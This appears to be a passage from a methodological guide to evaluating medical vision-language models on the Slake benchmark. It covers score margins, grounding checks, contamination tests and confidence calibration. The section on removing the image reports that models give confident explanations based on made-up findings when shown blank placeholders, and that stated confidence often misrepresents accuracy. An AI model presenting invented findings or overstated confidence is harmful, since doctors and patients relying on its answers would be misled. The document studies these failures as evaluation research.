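This calculation assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but Slake's questions share images, with about 4.3 closed-ended questions for each of the 96. To allow for this, multiply the margin by

√(1 + (4.3 − 1) × r),

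where r measures how strongly the results for one image go together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the model always gets all of an image's questions right or all of them wrong. With r at 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the margin grows from 3.4 to about 4.4 points. With r at 1, the test has only 96 independent pieces of evidence, and the margin is about 7.1 points.

Nobody needs to guess r, because a computer can estimate the margin directly from the results. Xie and colleagues use a method called the bootstrap, which works as follows for Slake:

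1. Draw 96 images at random from the test set, allowing the same image to come up more than once.
2. Take all the questions about the drawn images and calculate the model's accuracy on them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Because the method draws whole images, questions about the same image stay together, and the range widens if their results are related.

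Many published gaps between models are smaller than these margins. *RoiMAM* (2026) introduces a small medical model that scored 88.2% on Slake's 416 closed-ended questions, ahead of two other models at 88.1% and 87.7%. Each question is worth 0.24 points, so the model led the first by less than one question and the second by about two.

When two models answer the same questions, it is better to compare them on the questions where they disagree. LLaVA-Med got 355 closed-ended questions right with its standard image encoder and 361 with the biomedical one. Suppose the two versions disagreed on 30 questions, and the biomedical version was right on 18 of them and the standard version on 12. A fair coin flipped 30 times would give a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The six-question lead would then be weak evidence that the biomedical encoder is better.

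Chance also affects training, so the same recipe can produce models with different scores. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* reports that its fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 77.1% on closed-ended questions in one run and 80.1% in another with a different random seed. If a new training method gains three points in a single run, the gain may be due to chance.

### Current scores

The table below gives 2026 results on the English test questions. "No" in the second column means the testers used the model as released, though its developers may have already trained it on Slake. A dash marks a figure that the study doesn't give separately.

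| Model | Fine-tuned on Slake | Closed-ended | Open-ended | All questions | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No | 80.1% | 47.6% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 75.1% | 47.8% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 70.0% | 35.4% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Qwen-VL-Max | No | 66.9% | 51.2% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| GPT-5.1 | No | 58.1% | 40.6% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
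| GLM-4V-Plus | No | 49.7% | 47.6% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | No | 64.6% | 37.2% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 77.1% | 80.0% | – | Word overlap with synonyms |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | No | – | – | 44.3% | Exact match |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Yes | – | – | 63.9% | Exact match |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | No | – | – | 47.8% | Exact match |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Yes | – | – | 67.7% | Exact match |
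| Fleming-VL-8B | Yes | 86.9% | – | 80.0% | Language model as judge |
| MedMO-8B-Next | Yes | 83.0% | – | 81.6% | Language model as judge |
| LoFi | Yes | 88.5% | – | 84.9% | Language model as judge |

The word-overlap figures come from *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, and the exact-match figures come from Xie and colleagues. The last three rows come from *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (Kang, Yang and Li, 2026), which used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as the judge.

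The closed commercial models have improved quickly on closed-ended questions. GPT-5.1 scored 58.1%, not far above guessing, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% under the same prompt and scoring rule. GPT-5.5 matched the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the better of its two training runs, even though the testers did not fine-tune GPT-5.5 on Slake.

On open-ended questions, GPT-5.5 scores more than 30 points below the same fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was trained on Slake's wording, and its lead disappears on closed-ended questions, where wording matters less, so the gap doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model reads scans far better than GPT-5.5. Doctors would have to read GPT-5.5's rejected answers to tell how much of the gap is due to wording and how much to medical errors.

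For a study of model confidence, Xie and colleagues first trained two small models on Slake's training questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is right. Qwen3-VL-2B gained 19.6 points on the Slake test, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a medical model from Google, gained 19.9. On six other medical datasets that were not used in the training, their average gains were less than half as large, at 4.4 and 9.2 points.

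Kang and colleagues' own model, LoFi, has the highest score of the three in their comparison, 84.9%, and is by far the smallest. Its image encoder has about 400 million parameters and its language model 270 million, while each of the other two models has 8 billion. LoFi was trained to find organs and lesions in 1.37 million medical images before fine-tuning, which may explain part of its lead. But a model this small can't hold much medical knowledge, so its score suggests that Slake doesn't require much if a model has had enough training on similar questions.

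Fine-tuned models' scores on closed-ended questions have also shown no sign of progress in four years. LoFi's 88.5% and RoiMAM's 88.2% are both below the 91.10% that M2I2 reported in 2022, although the scoring rules may differ slightly. Errors in the reference answers could be one reason scores have stopped rising, because a model loses a point for a correct answer whenever the reference is wrong.

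The widest recent comparison supports the view that familiarity with this type of question matters a great deal. In *Sage-Med*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested their own medical model and 77 others on dozens of benchmarks. Across Slake, VQA-RAD and PathVQA, nine general-purpose Qwen3-VL models averaged 59.65%, and 22 medical models averaged 62.86%. Two medical families from Alibaba, Lingshu and ClinFusion, averaged 75.66%, 14.82 points above the average of all models. Their lead shrank to 4.47 points on 15 benchmarks that each cover one type of image or part of the body. Hu and colleagues think the likely reason is that these families trained on many radiology and pathology questions.

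Their study also suggests that using a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Across ten model families, the largest member beat the smallest by 9.90 points on medical text but only 4.34 points on medical images. Reasoning at length before answering made little difference on images, with models that do so averaging 48.09% on 22 image benchmarks, compared with 47.55% for models that answer directly.

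Hu and colleagues included four newer closed models: GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. They report no separate Slake scores for these models in their discussion of the results. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 71.49% over 45 medical benchmarks, compared with 59.84% for the best earlier medical model, so it would probably do well on Slake too. But the average includes text-only exams as well as images, so it can't be used to work out a Slake score. GPT-5.5 is therefore the newest closed model in these studies with its own Slake score, though it is no longer OpenAI's best model.

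Scores from different blocks of the table are not comparable. MedGemma's 67.7% and LoFi's 84.9% both cover all the English questions, and both models were fine-tuned on Slake. However, MedGemma's answers had to match the reference wording, while a lenient judge may have accepted LoFi's paraphrases, so the 17-point gap could come from the models, the scoring rules or both. Nor can we tell whether LLaVA-Med, with 83.08% in 2023, was better than GPT-5.5, with 47.6%, because only LLaVA-Med was fine-tuned and the two "recall" figures measure different things.

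Slake scores can be compared only between models tested in the same study, with the same questions, prompt, scoring rule and access to Slake's training set. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash can be compared this way, as can MedGemma before and after reinforcement learning. A buyer who wants to compare two models from different papers would have to run both again, which is a small job with 1,061 short questions.

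## Checking whether a Slake score comes from reading the image

A model can answer some Slake questions correctly without using the image. For example, "Which organ is part of the urinary system?" has few plausible answers, and "kidney" is a good guess whatever the scan shows. An answer has visual grounding if it depends on evidence in the image. Accuracy scores don't measure this, but a tester can by changing the model's input and checking whether its answers change. Checking whether the training data included the test material also helps.

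### Removing the image

The simplest check is to ask every question twice, once with the image and once without. If the score barely falls, most of it came from the words of the question.

Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) ran this check on several models in *RadImageNet-VQA*, which introduces a large dataset of CT and MRI questions. Without images, the models still got between 11.5% and 33% of the open-ended questions right across VQA-RAD and Slake. The paper shows Slake's separate results only as bars in a chart, and it doesn't compare them with a majority-answer baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer to each question.

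Slake's image counts give a rough idea of that baseline. If the doctors had asked each question about every image, always answering "CT" to "What modality is used to take this image?" would be right 44% of the time, because 282 of the 642 images are CT slices. Always answering "Chest" to the question about the body part would be right 34% of the time. One answer to the question about the scanning plane fits all 463 CT and MRI slices, or 72% of the images.

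By that standard, 33% without an image is not high. Someone who knew the patterns in Slake's questions and answers could score above that on each of these three open-ended questions without seeing a scan. A model that has never trained on Slake hasn't learned those patterns, but fine-tuning on 4,919 questions with heavily repeated wording is a good way to teach them. Even if the original model scores low without images, the fine-tuned version may rely on these patterns, so it needs its own text-only test.

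A simple baseline answers each test question with the most common answer to exactly the same wording in the training set. If this baseline scores 50%, and a fine-tuned model scores 55% without images and 80% with them, the images add 25 points. Most of the other 55 could be obtained by counting answers in the training set.

However, some questions can legitimately be answered without the image. A doctor who asks what the liver does wants the right answer, and a model doesn't need the scan to give it. Slake's English test set has 148 knowledge questions out of 1,061, so a model that got only those right, from memory, would score 14%. Butsanets and colleagues list "Where does the left renal vein connect to?" among the questions that models can answer without the image. The answer, the inferior vena cava, is standard anatomy, and it seems odd to penalize a model for knowing it.

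One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the same answer would be right for another patient. The left renal vein drains into the same vessel in almost everyone. But MedGemma-4B also answered "pneumonia" to "What disease is shown on the right lung?" with or without the image, and that answer would be dangerous for patients who have a different disease.

Testers can allow for this by reporting the text-only score separately for the 913 vision-only questions. But Slake's labels separate these questions only roughly, because some knowledge questions, such as the one about digestive organs, also depend on the image.

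Removing the image also tests whether a model's answers mention that the image is missing, and Butsanets and colleagues found that they rarely do. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images with blank placeholders in 60 Italian medical questions that require an image. All four models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, produced confident explanations based on made-up findings, so a fluent description of a scan is poor evidence that the model used it.

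### Swapping the image

A model given no image may behave differently simply because the input is unusual. Keeping the question but swapping in a different image is a fairer test in that respect. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried a plain grey image, the original image cut into squares and scrambled, and no image at all. They used 400 questions, 100 each from Slake, VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA.

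They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three versions of it with further training. One was trained on text-only medical questions and another on medical questions with images. The third, their own model CORAL, was rewarded during training for right answers and for changing its answer when a similar image with a different recorded answer replaced the original. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

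| Model | Real image | Grey image | Scrambled image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Extra training on text | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% |
| Extra training on images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The model with extra training on images scored only four points lower when it had no image. Its training rewarded right answers regardless of how it reached them, so it could improve by getting better at guessing from the question. It scored 20 points higher than the original Qwen model without an image, but only about two points higher with one.

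The same model lost 12.5 points when given a grey image, three times as many as when given no image. A tester who ran only one of these tests could judge the model quite differently depending on which one they chose, so both are worth running.

Zafar and colleagues also ran a harder swap on a larger set of questions, 500 from each benchmark. For each question, software looked for the most similar image with a different recorded answer. They scored the models against the original answer, so a model that reads images should lose a lot of accuracy. The swap lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones.

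That contrast is striking, but I would not be as quick as the paper to put it all down to models ignoring medical images.

A model that starts at 56.5% can't lose 61 points. As the paper describes it, the rule for choosing images also compares recorded answers without requiring them to answer the same question. For example, an abdominal slice with the answer "Yes" to a question about the liver could be paired with another abdominal slice with the answer "No" to a question about the brain. Both slices show a liver, so a model that still answers "Yes" to the liver question is right.

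Slake's organ labels allow a cleaner swap. A tester can take 100 questions such as "Does the picture contain liver?", replace each abdominal slice with a head slice, and know that the right answer has changed from "Yes" to "No". If a model answered "Yes" 95 times before the swap and still does 60 times afterwards, most of its original right answers are weak evidence that it saw a liver. The swap can also show whether a model's confidence falls when the organ is no longer in the image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scans of unusual anatomy, which also make the usual answer wrong.

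CORAL's results show how hard it is to train a model to rely on the image. On Slake, it scored 11 points higher than the original Qwen model, with a 95% interval of −2 to +24 points. But the gap between its scores on real and scrambled images grew by only one point. Across all four benchmarks, it gave the same answer to the real and the scrambled image 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model.

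Even the gain in accuracy is doubtful, because CORAL may have been trained on the questions used to test it. Its training pool included 416 closed-ended Slake pairs, exactly the number of closed-ended questions in Slake's English test set, and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge some overlap between their training and test benchmarks.

### Rewording the question

If a model understands a question and reads the answer from the image, rewording the question shouldn't change its answer. Ma and colleagues had their language model write ten versions of each Slake question. They counted how often a model gave the same answer to every version, and how often that answer was right.

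The correct answer to one Slake question about the shape of a kidney is "Irregular". The medical model MUMC gave that answer to six of the ten versions of the question. To "Describe the kidney's shape in the picture", it answered "yes". Its other wrong answers were "circular", "symmetrical to the bottom spine" and "symmetrical to the bone marrow". The image was the same each time, so the wording alone must have changed the answer.

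MUMC's developers reported a score of 84.9% on the original Slake questions, but Ma and colleagues measured 59.8% on the reworded ones. M2I2's score fell from 81.2% to 64.4%. After training on reworded questions, both models recovered to between 76% and 78%. A hospital could do the same, since new wordings are easy to generate.

The size of the fall is less certain because the higher scores come from other papers, and the models may not have had the same fine-tuning on Slake in both tests. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. "What is the largest organ in the picture?" became "Which organ is most visible in the picture?", which can have a different answer. The results for a third model, BiomedGPT, look unreliable. It got 18.2% of all the reworded questions right, but averaged 46.1% when the researchers scored each group of rewordings separately. Those two figures should be almost the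 same, because nearly every group had about ten versions.

Butsanets and colleagues found a similar problem in a more capable model. They asked GPT-5 about diseases that were absent from the image, so the right answer was always "no". GPT-5 answered correctly 73.7% of the time when the question began "Are there signs of", but only 8.4% of the time when it began "Is there evidence of". The two wordings were used with different images, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 65 points with about 200 questions per wording. MedGemma scored above 80% with both.

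Passing this rewording check is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) report in *Conviction Without Evidence* that the stability of a medical model's verdict is independent of its visual grounding. Rewording can therefore expose an unreliable model, but showing that a consistent model uses the image requires changing the image.

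### Supplying the location

A model may fail because it looks at the wrong part of the image. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* used Slake's bounding boxes to test this in two ways, by asking the model to find an organ and by showing it only the correct region.

The researchers scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect box scores 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.24, the best of the models used as released. A box always placed in the centre of the image scored 0.10, and two medical models, Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, scored below that. Small targets were the hardest. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.44 on the largest quarter of the targets and 0.06 on the smallest quarter, which is worrying because early tumours are small.

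The researchers then cropped the images to the correct boxes for 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities. Accuracy fell for every model, as the table of closed-ended results shows, whereas it should have risen if poor localization were the main problem.

| Model | Full image | Cropped to the correct box | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% | −11.5 |
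| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | −0.9 |

The paper's explanation is that cropping removes context. A close-up of a kidney doesn't show which side of the body it is on. Some questions become impossible to answer, since nobody could say where the liver is in an image from a crop that contains only the liver. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) counts 186 position questions in Slake's English test set, so they could make up nearly a third of the 589.

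The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established whether cropping hurts performance because it removes context or for other reasons, such as giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. To test this, they suggest widening the crop step by step around the same box and comparing it with a crop of the same size from a random place. For now, the result is a good reason not to crop images before asking questions.

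In the table, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell 18 points when most of the image was removed, so many of its right answers depended on the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy barely fell, but it had little room to fall because it was not far above guessing even with the full images.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's Slake score but leave it unable to show where its answer came from. After fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B no longer produced a usable box in any of 418 attempts. When asked to locate something, it replied with text such as "Left Lung". When the researchers added examples with correct boxes, about 15% of the training mix, its overlap score rose to 0.36 on images it hadn't trained on.

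The model's answers were about as accurate with the box training as without it. A model can apparently do well on Slake without being able to point to the organ in question. A doctor who wants to check an answer would clearly find the version that can point to the organ more useful, but a leaderboard of answer scores would not distinguish the two.

### Testing for contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if that model trained on the benchmark's test material. Slake has been public since 2021, and the developers of many models don't publish their training data. Xu and colleagues looked for indirect evidence of contamination by comparing Slake's test images with 1.85 million figures from PubMed Central, which also supplied LLaVA-Med's training images.

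Their near-neighbour method works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns every test image and every published figure into a vector.
2. For each test image, software finds the figure with the closest vector.
3. If the distance is below a cutoff, the software flags the test image. The researchers set the cutoff so that only 1% of a sample of published figures were that close to another figure in the archive.

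The method flagged 19 of Slake's 96 test images (19.8%) with one encoder and four (4.2%) with a second, stricter one. The rates for VQA-RAD were 4.9% and 0.9%. Neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings or 2,000 everyday photographs, so the method doesn't flag images indiscriminately.

The paper's abstract compares Slake's 19.8% with a rate below 0.9% for VQA-RAD, but those figures come from different encoders. With the same encoder, Slake's rate is still clearly higher, at four to five times that of VQA-RAD, although the stricter encoder's result is based on only four images.

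A flag means that a test image resembles a published figure. The researchers looked at all 20 images that either encoder had flagged, and at most one was an exact copy. The other 19 showed the same view as the matching figure but a different patient. Frontal chest X-rays look much alike, and some published figures were each the closest match for two Slake images.

Even an exact copy wouldn't prove that a model had memorized the answer, because the model may not have trained on that figure, and a figure in a paper comes with a caption rather than Slake's question and answer. Xu and colleagues checked whether four models assigned higher probability to the correct answers on flagged images than on the rest. The differences were small and went in both directions, so the similarity gave the models no measurable advantage.

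This matters for LLaVA-Med because it was trained on PubMed Central figures. Xu and colleagues didn't test LLaVA-Med, but it probably trained on many scans that look like Slake's. Learning from similar scans is the purpose of medical training, and it is different from having seen the test itself. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med got only 52% of Slake's closed-ended questions right, so it probably hadn't memorized the answers.

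Another of their tests found stronger evidence that a different model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, may have trained on Slake's test questions. A model trained on a benchmark file may assign the questions a higher probability in their original order than in a random one. On Slake's English test set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave only about 5 in 10,000 random orders a probability as high as the original order's. Two older general models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, didn't favor the original order. The researchers stress that a statistical signal is not proof. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B did train on the questions, it didn't learn them well, since it answered only 64.6% of the closed-ended ones correctly without fine-tuning.

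Xu and colleagues also tried two popular methods that flag questions that are suspiciously easy for a model. Both flagged BLIP-2, which has no known training on medical questions, about as strongly as the medical models. Short answers such as "Yes" are easy for many models to predict even without memorization, so the methods produced false positives. Contamination tests should therefore include a model that can't have seen the benchmark.

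### What a shortcut-resistant benchmark changes

Another approach is to build a test that is hard to pass without the image. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical image datasets, not including Slake. They gave 13 model configurations different parts of each question. The models averaged 62.6% with the full question and image, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

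The answer options contained clues. In about a fifth of the questions, the correct option was the longest. The researchers rewrote 306 of these questions to make a wrong option longer, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points, although the rewrites were meant to preserve the medical content. Slake questions have no answer options, so this clue is absent unless a tester adds a list of possible answers to the prompt.

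They then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions from three of the six datasets. They repaired or removed questions with shortcuts and favoured hard ones that depend on the image. The table compares the averages.

| What the model received | Six original datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
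| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

The image now adds 21 points instead of nine, so a change in score is more likely to reflect a change in how well a model reads images. But the 5.2% score without the image is far below the 20% or so expected from random guessing, since most of the source questions have five options. This suggests that the selection favoured questions that text-only guesses get wrong. Another model that guesses differently might do better without the image.

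The full score of 26.6% is also an imperfect measure of ability. The researchers attributed 29 of 70 sampled errors mainly to problems with the question or its data. Models did slightly better without the question text than with it, which would be strange if every question were sound. Wang and colleagues therefore call the set "shortcut-mitigated" rather than shortcut-free. They note that a patient's history or a visible chest tube can be legitimate evidence in one question and give away the answer in another, so someone has to judge each question separately.

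Filtering Slake in the same way would be possible, but it would make scores less precise. MedQA-MM kept 22.6% of its candidate questions. At that rate, Slake's English test set would shrink from 1,061 questions to about 240, and the score of a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points either way.

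## Obtaining a confidence score and measuring its calibration

Even when a model uses the image, a doctor needs a confidence score to decide which answers to check. Vision-language models output text, so a tester must first choose how to get a score. The four common ways are to use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it whether its answer is true, and measure how much its answers agree when the question is repeated.

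### Token probabilities

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them. For yes/no questions, Byun and colleagues describe adding up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes", such as "Yes" and "YES", and doing the same for "no". If "yes" totals 0.90 and "no" totals 0.08, the confidence in "yes" is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.08) = 0.92.

The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities. If "left" has a probability of 0.80 and "lung" then has 0.95, "left lung" has 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Longer answers usually score lower because they contain more tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduce this effect by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which here amounts to taking √0.76 = 0.87. They acknowledge that the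 adjustment has little theoretical justification.

Token probabilities can also understate a model's confidence when the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model may consistently identify the same structure but split its probability between "left ventricle" and "the left ventricular region", so that neither wording scores high. Partly for this reason, Byun and colleagues don't use token probabilities on their own.

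Some companies don't provide token probabilities, which can be much better at detecting errors than a model's stated confidence. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a July 2026 study of two small models, found that in the best case token probabilities identified errors almost perfectly, while the same model's stated confidence was no better than chance.

Researchers with full access to a model can also train a small network to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right, as Xie and colleagues do. Such a network may learn shortcuts, such as relying on the wording of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to predict whether a text model's repeated answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the classifiers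 worked, 12 of 24 did no better than a program that used only the words of the question.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Verbalized confidence is a number that the model writes in its output. In their basic prompt, Byun and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%. They also tried asking for reasoning first, warning of a penalty for confident mistakes, asking for three guesses with a probability for each, and asking for the confidence in a second message. In another version, they asked for a phrase such as "highly likely", which the software converted to 0.90.

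Asking a model to state its confidence works with any model, including those that a hospital can reach only through a company's website. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the confidence ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated was typically better calibrated than confidence estimated from their repeated answers. Those models are now old, and the questions had no images.

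The stated numbers are less precise than they look. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six newer models on text questions and found that the three numbers each model gave most often made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions and got only 79% of those right. For every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than a scale from 0 to 100.

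The form of the request matters even more. Ghosh and Kumar's team asked text models to express confidence as a number, as one of five phrases, and by choosing to answer or pass. The correlations between the three measures ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers identically. In the answer-or-pass version, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

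A stated confidence figure may also depend little on what the model wrote about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the visual description that came before the confidence figure in Qwen3-VL-8B's output. In roughly 64% to 73% of cases, the model's probabilities for the possible confidence figures barely changed.

If token probabilities are available, a tester can get a finer score by averaging the confidence figures the model might have stated, weighted by their probabilities. Two answers with the same stated confidence can then have different scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this with the digits 0 to 9, each representing the midpoint of a ten-percentage-point range. If a model gives "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.3 and "5" 0.1, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

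### Asking whether the answer is true

In the P(True) method, the model answers a question and then receives the question again with its own answer. It chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability of "(A)" is the confidence score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced the method and found that, without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated.

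Adding examples improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for questions with short answers. A tester without access to token probabilities can ask the true/false question ten times and count the replies, as Tian and colleagues did, but this takes ten queries per answer instead of one.

### Agreement among repeated answers

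Sampling-based confidence is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Byun and colleagues drew 20 answers per question. They simulated smaller samples and found that 10 to 20 answers are enough for stable calibration results.

Suppose a model answers "Where is the abnormality?" ten times:

| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| Right lung | 4 |
| The right lung | 3 |
| Left lung | 2 |
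| Heart | 1 |

Confidence in "right lung" is 0.7 if the software treats the first two answers as the same, but 0.4 if it compares only the exact text.

Lexical similarity avoids this choice by measuring how many words the answers share. Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding*, applied it to LLaVA-Med v1.5 on Slake. It is the average similarity over all pairs of answers. The usual score for a pair, called ROUGE-L, is

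2 × words shared in the same order ÷ total words in both answers.

"Right lung" and "The right lung" score 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and "Right lung" and "Left lung" score 2 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the average score here is 0.58. The second pair shows the weakness of this method, because the answers get 0.5 for sharing a word even though they name opposite sides of the body. "CT" and "computed tomography" would score 0 despite meaning the same thing.

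Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and the simplest version works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where Σ means adding up over the groups and ln is the natural logarithm.

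The ten answers form groups of seven, two and one, so the entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

Without grouping, the four wordings would give an entropy of 1.28, which overstates the disagreement. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree and ln 10 = 2.30 when all ten differ. Wienholt and colleagues used a version of this measure, a scatter score, to filter GPT-4o's radiology answers.

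A tester can turn entropy into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum possible value and subtracting the result from 1. An entropy of 0.80 with a maximum of 2.30 gives a score of 1 − 0.80 ÷ 2.30 = 0.65. Because entropy is not a probability, answers with this score are not necessarily right 65% of the time.

The result also depends on the grouping. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Right upper lobe" implies "right lung", but not the reverse, so the two go in separate groups even if the doctor only wanted to know the side. Their software's judgements matched human labels for 92.7% of the answers checked on one general-knowledge dataset and 95.5% on another. Byun and colleagues replaced it with a small language model because software trained on general text may not recognise equivalent medical terms.

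A more serious weakness of agreement is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy isn't suited to detecting such errors. These errors aren't rare on Slake, since Padhi and colleagues found consistently wrong answers in 25 of 75 cases they checked by hand.

### Cost and access

The table below compares the methods on open-ended questions. The token counts come from Byun and colleagues, except the one for the true/false method, which is an estimate of one token more than a plain answer.

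| Method | Runs per question | Output tokens | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | About 7 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 | About 40 | Text only |
| Stated confidence for three guesses | 1 | About 92 | Text only |
| True or false | 2 | About 8 | Token probabilities |
| Agreement among ten answers | 10 | About 72 | Text only |
| The same, with reasoning before each answer | 10 | About 1,445 | Text only |

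Ten short answers use less than twice as many output tokens as one answer with a stated confidence. Sampling uses far more tokens when each run includes reasoning. These counts exclude image processing, which a company may charge for on every run, and grouping the answers by meaning. Sampling needn't be slow, because the runs are independent and can happen at the same time.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

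Whatever method produces the scores, the tester can check them in the same way. Consider a test of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 52 | 65% | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| **Average or total** | **100** | **62** | **62%** | |

A reliability diagram plots each group's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points, (0.95, 0.65) and (0.60, 0.50), both lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. A good diagram also gives the number of answers in each group, because the points don't show that one group has four times as many answers as the other.

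Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.26. Many later studies take the measure from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that neural networks could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer classification errors.

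An average across bins can hide a large error in one bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests using the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, where large errors are especially harmful. It is 0.30 here. This measure can be very noisy, because a bin with two answers counts as much as one with 200.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) deals with uneven bins by sorting the answers by confidence and cutting them into groups of equal size:

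ACE = (1 ÷ number of groups) × Σ |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|.

Byun and colleagues use ACE as their main measure because most of their models' scores are close to 1, which leaves the other equal-width bins nearly empty. If the example's 100 answers are divided into five groups of 20, and the correct answers among the 80 high-confidence ones are spread evenly, its ACE is (0.10 + 4 × 0.30) ÷ 5 = 0.26, the same as its ECE.

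### Brier score and AUROC

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (confidence − result)².

A lower score is better. In the example, each wrong answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.95² = 0.90 to the total, and each right one adds 0.05² = 0.0025. The score over all 100 answers is 0.306.

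The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare the calibration of two models. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives 100% confidence is overconfident, but its score is 0.05. That is better than the 0.24 of a perfectly calibrated model that is right 62% of the time and gives 62% confidence for every answer.

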